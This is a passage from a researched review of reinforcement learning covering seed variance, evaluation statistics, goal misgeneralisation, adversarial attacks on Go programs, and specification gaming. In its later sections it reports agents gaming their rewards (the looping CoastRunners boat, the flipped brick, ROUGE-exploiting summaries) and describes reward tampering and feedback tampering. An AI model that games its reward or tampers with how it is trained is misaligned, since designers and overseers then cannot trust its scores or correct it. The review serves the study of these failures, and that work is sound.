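|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
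| TRPO | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Walker2d, ordinary PPO scores 501 higher than ordinary TRPO, but without its extra changes PPO is slightly behind. On Humanoid, TRPO with the changes does better than PPO. Across the three tasks, adding the changes shifted scores by up to 557, while switching algorithms with the changes held fixed shifted them by at most 242.

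Engstrom and colleagues also removed clipping and kept a tuned selection of the other changes. The returns were close to ordinary PPO's on Hopper and Humanoid and 13% lower on Walker2d, so clipping may help somewhat, but it can't explain most of PPO's success. Their analysis suggests this is because clipping stops pushing on an action's probability only after the limit has been crossed, so it can't prevent a large step from overshooting. In their measurements, PPO regularly exceeded the limit that clipping was supposed to enforce.

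*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) extended this kind of test to a much longer list of choices, with more than 250,000 training runs in five environments. Performance depended surprisingly heavily on the distribution of actions that the untrained policy produces. This would make sense if the first data an agent collects affects all of its later training.

### Better statistics from few runs

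The obvious remedy is to run more seeds, but that takes a lot of computing time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimate that five full-length runs on each of about 50 Atari games would take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. To find out how much they could learn from a few runs, they trained five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in the shorter Atari 100k test. They then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs and treated each sample as a separate published experiment.

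The median scores varied so much that it took 50 to 100 runs per game to estimate them well, while most papers had used three or five. Detecting a true improvement of 25% took about 25 runs, and detecting one of 10% took about 100. Some published rankings were probably wrong. An agent called CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's reported score relied on a maximum over evaluations, which favours lucky results. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL.

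They recommended the interquartile mean instead of the median. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it averages the middle 130 of the 260 scores. A median over games depends on the one or two games in the middle, so it could stay the same even if almost half the games had scores of zero. The interquartile mean uses more of the data, so its estimates are more precise for the same number of runs.

They also wanted every score to come with a confidence interval, and proposed a stratified bootstrap to calculate it:

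1. For each game, draw as many scores as there were runs, at random, allowing the same score to come up more than once.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of all the scores drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Bootstrap intervals are unrelated to the bootstrapping that makes value estimates diverge. They worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends them as the default, though it notes that classical intervals based on Student's t-distribution need less data when their assumptions hold.

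These tools cast doubt on many claims of progress on other benchmarks too. For Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the probability that a new algorithm beats the one it was said to improve on in a randomly chosen game. The probability was only 50–70% for several algorithms and 40–50% for one.

Some researchers had proposed fixing the seeds so that everyone would get the same results. Agarwal and colleagues rejected this because it doesn't show how an algorithm would do with other seeds, and because the chosen seeds might favour some algorithms.

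The interquartile mean ignores the worst quarter of runs, so it is a poor test of repeatability. Agarwal and colleagues also proposed the performance profile, which is better for this purpose because it plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score, so failed runs stay visible.

### When one good run is enough

Irpan's hypothetical finance company can tolerate failed runs because it trains three trading agents and uses the best. If each run works with probability 0.7, at least one of the three will work 97% of the time. If a method succeeds only 20% of the time, as random search did on Walker2d, three runs will produce a success 49% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to reach 95%. Fourteen runs may still be practical if each takes minutes.

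The company also has to recognise the good agent, and the best result in a noisy test is partly luck. Suppose none of the three agents affects revenue, and each live test has a typical error of two percentage points. The agent with the best result will still appear to raise revenue by 1.7% on average. Testing it again on new data would reveal that the gain was luck.

One good run is therefore enough if training is cheap, testing is safe and accurate, and the chosen policy stays fixed in a setting like the one where it passed the test. The argument fails if the company retrains the agent every month, because any new run could fail, or if the agent keeps learning after deployment, because its policy could get worse. One good run also doesn't show that one algorithm is better than another, because that claim is about future runs.

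### Noise in tests of reasoning models

The same difficulties arose when developers began using RL to train language models on problems with checkable answers. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its score varies between runs of the same test, even after training is finished. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small open models on the same mathematics tests 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to choose words. The standard deviation of the scores was between 5 and 15 percentage points. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a commonly used test, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. Changing the computer also changed scores, by up to 8% for one model.

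They then retested several models that other teams had trained with RL, averaging ten attempts at the AIME for each. Most of these models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek's R1. The starting model scored 28.7%. Three Open-RS versions, whose developers had reported strong gains, scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, differences that are within the noise. Only DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, improved clearly across the tests.

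Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that a reliable recipe for RL was still lacking, but in their own results RL worked better on models without this head start. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 64.3% to 79.4% on a larger test of 500 problems, far more than chance could explain. The models were all small and dated from early 2025 or before, so the study is weak evidence about the much larger RL runs that followed.

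Repeated tests of a finished model also can't show how a second training run would have turned out. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than the effect of any change to the data or method in the study. In the worst run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. This result concerns fine-tuning in general and isn't necessarily due to RL, but an RL study that trains each model once faces the same uncertainty.

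### Can developers predict a large run?

Repeating a run and keeping the best is impractical when the run is very expensive. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train R1-Zero, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make such runs predictable instead. They fitted this S-shaped curve to the early part of a run:

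R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the share of answers the model gets right after an amount of computation C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1.7, the value in the largest run, doubling the computation from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 76% of the possible gain, and ten times C_mid gives 98%.

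The main experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the model attempted 1,000 problems outside its training set, 16 times each. For a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out the earliest and least regular part, and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The second half followed the prediction closely and levelled off near 0.65. They also repeated a smaller run three times, and the fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015, which is much more consistent than Irpan's pendulum results.

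Getting there took careful engineering. The initial recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers were so long that they were cut off. Another fault was hard to notice. Because of rounding, the program that generated answers and the one that updated the model computed slightly different probabilities for each word. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so the errors affected training. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Implementation details can therefore still matter as much as they did for PPO and TRPO, although this fix made little difference to the same model once the rest of the recipe had improved.

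The design of the final recipe, ScaleRL, may explain why its runs were so consistent. The model has already learned from text and worked solutions, so it gets some problems right from the start and doesn't depend on a lucky discovery. It makes 16 attempts at each problem and learns by comparing each attempt's reward with their average. ScaleRL doesn't use a critic to estimate future rewards, so there are no bootstrapped values to diverge. This is an inference from how the method works, and three repeat runs can't confirm it.

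The predictions have limits. Khatri and colleagues chose ScaleRL partly because it was stable, and other recipes may not follow the curve. They forecast a run to about twice the computation already spent, on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. The forecast also depends on the type of curve. A power law is the usual choice for predicting ordinary language-model training, but one fitted to the first half of the same large run predicted that the model would eventually get every answer right.

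*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation. Both curves matched the data they were fitted to almost perfectly. Their forecasts for up to twice as much computation were very reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning, where training was noisier. Performance usually levels off so late in training that most developers with limited budgets can't afford to reach that point. The simpler curve has no ceiling, so they can't use it to predict where progress will stop.

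## Why do trained agents fail when conditions change?

Training can succeed with every random seed and still produce an agent that works only in the conditions it trained in. Atari scores don't reveal this, because each agent is trained and tested on the same game. Irpan repeated a joke that deep RL is the only area of machine learning where it is "socially acceptable to train on the test set". In supervised learning, researchers keep some labelled examples out of training to check whether the model has merely memorised the answers, but testing an agent in its training environment doesn't provide that check.

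Irpan saw this effect in his own research, when he and his colleagues trained an agent on a simple two-player game with a known best strategy. The agent trained only against an opponent that played perfectly. It did very well against that opponent but worse against opponents that made mistakes.

### Partners from another run

Agents that train together can also overfit to each other. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) measured this with a game of laser tag. Two agents move around a grid. Each sees only the area near it and scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. The researchers trained several pairs, changing only the random seed, and then had agents from different pairs play each other. They calculated the proportional loss in reward as (D − O) / D, where D is the average total reward of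 agents that trained together and O is the average for agents from separate runs.

On the smallest map, agents scored an average of 30.44 with the partners they had trained with and 20.03 with unfamiliar partners, a loss of 34%. On two larger maps, the losses were 63% and 72%. The agents could see less of these maps, so they probably relied more on what they had learned about one partner's habits. In two other games, where the agents collected apples or walked to a destination, the losses were only 0.3% and 2.2% because those games need little coordination.

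Lanctot and colleagues then trained each agent against a mixture of policies of varying skill. This cut the laser-tag losses to between 5.5% and 15%. On the smallest map, scores fell slightly for agents that had trained together (to 28.20) but rose considerably for agents from separate runs (to 26.63).

### How many levels are enough?

CoinRun is a video game that researchers at OpenAI built to measure overfitting. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so there is no shortage of new ones for testing. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. These are the average success rates over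 five runs for two networks, the small one used in DQN and a deeper one called IMPALA:

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
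| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks were almost perfect on those levels but failed a third of the new ones. An agent with unlimited levels played about two million of them, so an agent with only 100 must have played each one roughly 20,000 times. After that much repetition, a network can associate each picture with the right jump. Memorisation earns the same training reward as a general ability to judge gaps and monsters, so the reward doesn't favour the general ability.

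The number of levels needed depends on the task. In randomly generated mazes, the deeper network solved 92% of its 1,000 training mazes but only 68% of new ones, and the gap didn't close until there were about 128,000 training mazes. When levels were scarce, supervised-learning techniques such as penalising large network weights or covering random patches of the screen with random colours helped, but making the agent take occasional random actions helped more. Combining the supervised-learning techniques added little, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that they all address similar causes.

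### The coin that moved

An agent that fails a level of ordinary CoinRun dies or runs out of time because it lacks the skill to finish. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this failure of capability from goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Their main experiment changed only the coin's position in CoinRun. The coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level in training, but could be anywhere the agent could reach in testing. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

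An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar test in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, while a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

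The reward in this experiment was correct, since it paid 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. It still couldn't teach the agent to want the coin, for the following reasons:

1. Let R be the actual reward, 10 points for touching the coin. Let R′ be an imaginary reward of 10 points for reaching the end of the level.
2. In every training level the coin is at the end. An attempt that earns 10 points under R therefore also earns 10 under R′, and an attempt that earns nothing under one earns nothing under the other.
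3. The return Gₜ is then the same under both rewards at every step of every episode.
4. The training algorithm uses the reward only to compute returns and estimates of them. With the same random seed, training on R and training on R′ would make identical updates and end with identical networks.
5. The choice between the two goals therefore depends on something other than the reward, such as which one is easier for the network to learn. Moving right appears to be easier than finding a coin.
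6. When the coin moves, R and R′ differ for the first time, but training is already over.

More training on the same levels wouldn't help, and neither would a bigger reward for the coin, because both would strengthen the two goals equally.

This failure differs from specification gaming because the CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward function as written, whereas an agent that games its specification scores well. The designers can't fix the problem by correcting the reward, because the reward already describes what they want. The agent's behaviour alone doesn't show which problem it has. Step 4 implies that if the designers had used R′ by mistake, training would have produced exactly the same agent, running past the same coins. But that agent would have received the maximum reward, and the fault would have been in the reward function.

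The two goals don't have to match perfectly in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

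### In what sense does the agent have a goal?

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it gets a low reward in new conditions and its path is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following an arbitrary rule. They tested the definition in a small grid world. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for a policy that reliably went to the target's old location, and 7% for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

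Even in CoinRun, it isn't obvious which goal the agent learned. "Move right" and "go to the wall" both fit the first experiment, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

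Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its results. But when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after making a mistake. Their analysis suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin. If so, a moved coin can't look unfamiliar to the agent, and "pursuing the wrong goal" describes its behavior without implying that it chose between two goals.

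### Varying the training conditions

The obvious remedy is to train the agent on levels where the coin isn't always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at reaching moved coins, even though an agent that ignored the coin would have lost its reward in at most those 2% of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level.

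Slightly varying the training conditions doesn't always prevent an agent from failing when conditions change. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game where the cheese it had to reach was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Training with the cheese placed at different spots in a region around the corner helped more as the region grew, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

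Domain randomisation applies the same idea to a whole simulator. At the start of each episode, the program draws new settings ξ, such as friction, masses or lighting, from a range p that the designers choose. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average return over that range:

J(π) = average over ξ drawn from p of [ expected return of π under settings ξ ]

When friction varies between training episodes, a policy that depends on one exact value does badly in most of them, so training pushes the policy towards behaviour that works across the range. If the range is wide enough, the real world should be like one more random draw, which is why robotics teams use this method for sim-to-real transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also lists background textures and object properties among the things researchers vary.

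Irpan agreed that training on a wide enough range of environments should, in principle, solve the overfitting problem, but he doubted that deep RL could yet cope with so much variety. The formula also shows why variety may not be enough:

- Training covers only what the designers thought to vary. The agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 different levels, but none of them had the coin anywhere except at the end.
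- A high average allows rare disasters. If the floor is icy in 1% of episodes, an agent that always falls on ice loses about 1% of its reward.
- A wider range is harder to learn. If the agent can't tell whether it is holding a light object or a heavy one, it has to settle for a grip that suits neither perfectly.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

A rare disaster matters much more when an opponent can cause it deliberately. KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public and plays far better than any human. It learned through self-play, as AlphaGo did in part. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether playing so many games against a strong opponent had left KataGo without simple weaknesses. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to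 train KataGo.

An adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet amateurs easily beat the adversary. It wins by steering the game towards an unusual ring-shaped arrangement of stones that KataGo misjudges, which leads KataGo to make a losing blunder. The same approach worked against other leading Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

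KataGo lost these games because it plays badly in a small set of positions that seldom came up in self-play. It is still strong at ordinary Go. It beats professionals, while even amateurs beat the adversary. It also learned the intended goal, since its training rewarded winning. Its superhuman average performance gave no warning of how badly it could do in the worst case.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They trained new adversaries against each one, because a defence that stops only the old attack is of little use.

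KataGo's developer first tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of self-play games from examples of it. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary, but a new adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version by exploiting a quite different mistake. This adversary did worse when KataGo searched more deeply. Another won 56% of its games against the stronger May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, about a thousand times what it needs to play at a superhuman level.

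For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other, taking turns for nine rounds. The final defender beat almost every earlier attacker, but the last attacker still won 42% of its games at the same depth of search. They also trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the defender's computation. This attacker won 81% of its games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096, so the training had made the program harder to attack.

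The third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Some people had suspected that the original design caused the trouble with large rings. But the new program lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it, so that design can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that plays only against its equal may never come across certain mistakes.

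They found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In the arms race, finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computation as the defence. They suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks, or updating the program while it is under attack. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, as Lanctot and colleagues did for laser tag.

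### Do language-model agents carry over what they learn?

The agents described so far began training with no knowledge of the world. A language model has already learned from a large amount of text before RL begins, so it might apply a new skill more widely. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examined this by training models on some interactive tasks and testing them on others.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small models in five text environments, one at a time. These are the changes in the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model, in percentage points:

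| Training environment | Same environment | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Skills carried over well within one environment. A model that practised only on easy shopping tasks improved by 60 points on hard ones. Across environments, the average gain was just 3.4 points. Gains were larger between related tasks; for example, practice with the search engine raised the shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1. The worst result came from training on BabyAI, which cut the shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to depend on the list.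 This failure resembles the one in CoinRun, since the model relied on something that was always present in training but missing afterwards.

Liu and colleagues found larger drops in performance when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, repeating each experiment with three seeds. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, cut the model's success rate at online shopping from 34.4% to 15.0%. Training on shopping cut its success rate at household chores from 25.8% to 10.8%. The drop in shopping may be partly due to the model forgetting a new skill, because it could hardly shop at all until the researchers gave it 20 steps of RL on shopping.

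They then tried a form of domain randomisation for text. They added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions the model received in half of the training episodes. The Sokoban-trained model's shopping score rose from 15.0% to 24.8%, and the shopping-trained model's score on chores rose from 10.8% to 17.8%. Both scores were still below their starting points, and a few others fell slightly, so the method reduced the losses but did not produce a general skill.

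Training in environments with long descriptions and long plans harmed other abilities least, while realism seemed not to matter. Liu and colleagues treat this as suggestive because they compared only four environments.

Fine-tuning on examples before RL protected some abilities but made others easier to lose. The examples included shopping but not Sokoban. After this fine-tuning, training on Sokoban reduced the model's shopping success by 11% of its starting value, compared with 56% without the examples. But training on shopping reduced its Sokoban success by 36%, whereas without the examples Sokoban success hardly changed.

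Changing what the agent practises may work better. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) compares ordinary RL with meta-RL, which trains an agent to explore and adapt to a task. Both methods trained agents on four kinds of household chore. Agents trained with ordinary RL succeeded on 68% to 96% of new examples of those chores, but on only 58% and 36% of two kinds they had never practised. Meta-RL agents reached 81% and 50% on those two kinds. The unseen chores took place in the same simulated household, so this is a milder test than moving to a different environment.

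Other results are more encouraging. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which agents trained on sequences of related tasks improved on harder versions and, to some degree, in unfamiliar environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. RL on computer-terminal data alone raised its terminal score from 32.8 to 47.0, and its scores in three other areas, including web search and software engineering, rose by 5 to 12 points. The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments behave. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so some may come from learning the prediction task itself, which was the same in all four areas. Predicting how an environment will respond is also a different skill from acting well in it.

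Training in several environments is the most direct remedy. Xi and colleagues trained a model in their five environments one after another, and it did about as well as a model trained on a mixture of them. Models usually forgot little of what they had learned earlier. One that learned shopping and then TextCraft scored 86.3 on shopping, down from 86.5. Training on BabyAI still did harm, however. A model trained only on TextCraft scored 38.3 on shopping, which it had never practised, but 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. These experiments used small models and at most five environments, so they don't show how far a much larger model would generalise after training on a wide range of tasks.

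## What is specification gaming, and why do reward functions invite it?

In specification gaming, an agent satisfies the literal specification of a task but not the designer's intention. Such an agent can score very well and still fail at the task, unlike the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, which scored badly on its own reward function. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework to get a good mark. They had collected about 60 examples from AI research. Their use of "specification" covers the training environment and any extra rewards as well as the main reward function, because designers choose all of these and a mistake in any of them can let an agent score well without doing the task.

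### What counts as gaming

Reward hacking is a narrower term for when the agent exploits a flaw in the reward or in the mechanism that computes it. A simulated robot that uses unrealistic physics to slide instead of walking is gaming its task, even if the code that measures distance is correct. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object to both terms because using them blames the agent for correctly optimising a formula that somebody else got wrong.

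*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. An agent that overwrote the memory holding its reward would be tampering. So would an agent that influenced how people train its reward function, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls feedback tampering. The boundary is blurred, however. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) points out that a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects, so failing to penalise it is also a mistake in the reward function.

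An agent may earn reward by exploiting a software bug, but the bug itself isn't specification gaming. Bugs and gaming usually have different symptoms. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a bug in what the agent observes makes learning unstable or impossible, whereas in reward hacking the reward rises but the real measure of success doesn't. The book therefore recommends logging that measure separately. In its example, a drone that earns reward for covering users hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low, a problem the reward alone wouldn't reveal.

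A surprising solution can also be legitimate. AlphaGo's Move 37, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, astonished experts and proved pivotal. People don't call it gaming, because the designers wanted AlphaGo to win. But Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to separate desirable surprises from undesirable ones, and they place both on a spectrum.

An anecdote that Irpan heard in a researcher's talk shows how hard the definition can be to apply. A simulated robot hand had to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail, and its reward was based on how far the nail went in. The robot punched the nail in with its own limb. This was an ugly but legitimate solution if the researcher only wanted the nail in the hole, but it was gaming if the researcher wanted a robot that could use tools. The researcher then added a reward for picking up the hammer, which suggests that the goal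 was tool use, but the robot picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

Whether the robot gamed its specification cannot be judged from its behaviour alone, because it depends on what the designer intended, and designers may not know exactly what they want until they see a solution they dislike. A useful check is whether the designer would accept the same behaviour from a real robot. Punching nails would probably damage a real hand, and the reward did not account for that.

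### The boat in the lagoon

The best-known case comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. OpenAI was measuring the performance of RL systems on a set of racing games, including CoastRunners. Most people would understand the goal of CoastRunners as finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, though, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced.

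The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after being hit. It turned in a large circle, timing its movement to knock over each target just as it came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally.

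The experiment succeeded as a test of whether the algorithm could maximise a score. Krakovna and colleagues argue more generally that an exploit can be a good sign for someone developing algorithms and a problem for someone who wants the task done. The post annoyed Irpan at first, because he thought it blindingly obvious that RL does strange things when the reward is wrong. He changed his mind when he wrote his own essay and couldn't find a more compelling video of the problem.

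### Why going in circles can pay

A small model with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a boat can finish the race at step 40, which pays 100 points and ends the episode. It can instead go round a five-step loop that pays 4 points at the end of each lap, forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two choices are worth:

Finishing: 100 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67

Looping: 4 × (0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + …) = 4 × 0.99⁵ / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 78

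The best policy is never to finish, although the finishing bonus is 25 times what a lap pays. To make finishing the better choice, the designer would have to raise the bonus above about 116. The answer depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Value of finishing (bonus of 100) | Value of looping | Bonus needed for finishing to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 14 | 106 |
| 0.97 | 30 | 24 | 82 |
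| 0.99 | 67 | 78 | 116 |
| 0.999 | 96 | 798 | 830 |

At a discount factor of 0.999, distant laps keep nearly all their value, so looping is worth much more than finishing. At 0.95, looping is still worth slightly more, because the finish is too far away to count for much. A bonus of 100 makes finishing the better choice only if the discount factor lies between about 0.953 and 0.987. A designer who tested the reward at 0.97 would see boats finish the race, but could then cause them to loop by changing the discount factor, which appears to have nothing to do with the goal.

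A time limit wouldn't solve the problem either. With no discounting and a limit of 1,000 steps, the best policy is to do 192 laps for 768 points and then finish in the last 40 steps. Rewarding each target only once would solve it, because repeat laps would earn no points.

In the model, finishing an episode also stops a steady stream of rewards, which gives the agent a reason to avoid finishing. If most rewards are negative, the agent has a reason to end the episode early instead. Irpan reports that a colleague was training an agent to navigate a room, with episodes that ended when it walked out of bounds. The colleague hadn't added a penalty for leaving, and the agent learned to leave at once, since a quick exit with a reward of 0 was better than risking a long series of negative rewards.

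### Shaped rewards and weak metrics

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that these cases have more in common than careless design. The flaws in the reward functions have different causes, but in each case the agent searches for any behaviour that earns a high reward, while the reward function stays fixed whatever the agent finds.

One cause of specification gaming is a badly shaped reward. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated robot arm that had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. When rewarded only for stacking, the agent never learned the full task. The researchers therefore added rewards of 0.125 for reaching the first brick and 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm, compared with 1 for stacking.

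During the design of these rewards, one agent learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the program measured the brick's height from its bottom face, which is high off the table when the brick is upside down. A fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Any one of these conditions is easy to forget, because people take them all for granted when they imagine a stacked brick.

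Another agent held the brick but didn't stack it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. This resembles the boat's repeated laps but may be a different failure. If stacking would have earned more reward in total, the agent was stuck in a poor local optimum, not gaming the reward function.

A second cause is a metric that tracks quality only while nobody is optimising it. ROUGE scores a summary by how many words and word sequences it shares with a summary written by a person. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compares three ways of training a program to summarise news stories. The first imitated human summaries, the second used RL with a version of ROUGE as the reward, and the third combined the two objectives. Five people rated each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10:

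| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| RL on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

RL gave the highest ROUGE scores and the least readable summaries. One summary of a motor-racing story began well but broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary of the same story scored 41.58. The fragments were easy to produce and matched words in the human summary.

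Training on both ROUGE and imitation lost some of the gain in ROUGE but produced the summaries that people liked best. Imitation rewards text that resembles human writing, so it penalised the fragments that ROUGE allowed. It didn't, however, make the summaries true. The combined model's summary of the same story, for example, said that the driver Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain."

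### Simulator flaws and fooled judges

Agents can also exploit an error in the simulated world. One simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In another story Irpan heard, a robot arm had to reach a point above a table, but the program defined that point relative to the table, and nobody had fixed the table in place. The arm slammed the table so hard that the table fell over, and the target landed next to the end of the arm.

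Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases are relevant to real machines, even though the physical world has no simulator bugs, because the underlying problem is a false assumption and people make those about the real world too. For example, the designers of a system that directs traffic might assume that the road network's software has no security holes. Skalse and colleagues cite a physical case from 2002, in which an evolutionary search meant to design an oscillator circuit produced one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

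OpenAI suggested that a small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. People can often recognise a good result that they would struggle to define. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person repeatedly watched two short clips of an agent and chose the better one. A program learned a reward function from these choices. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

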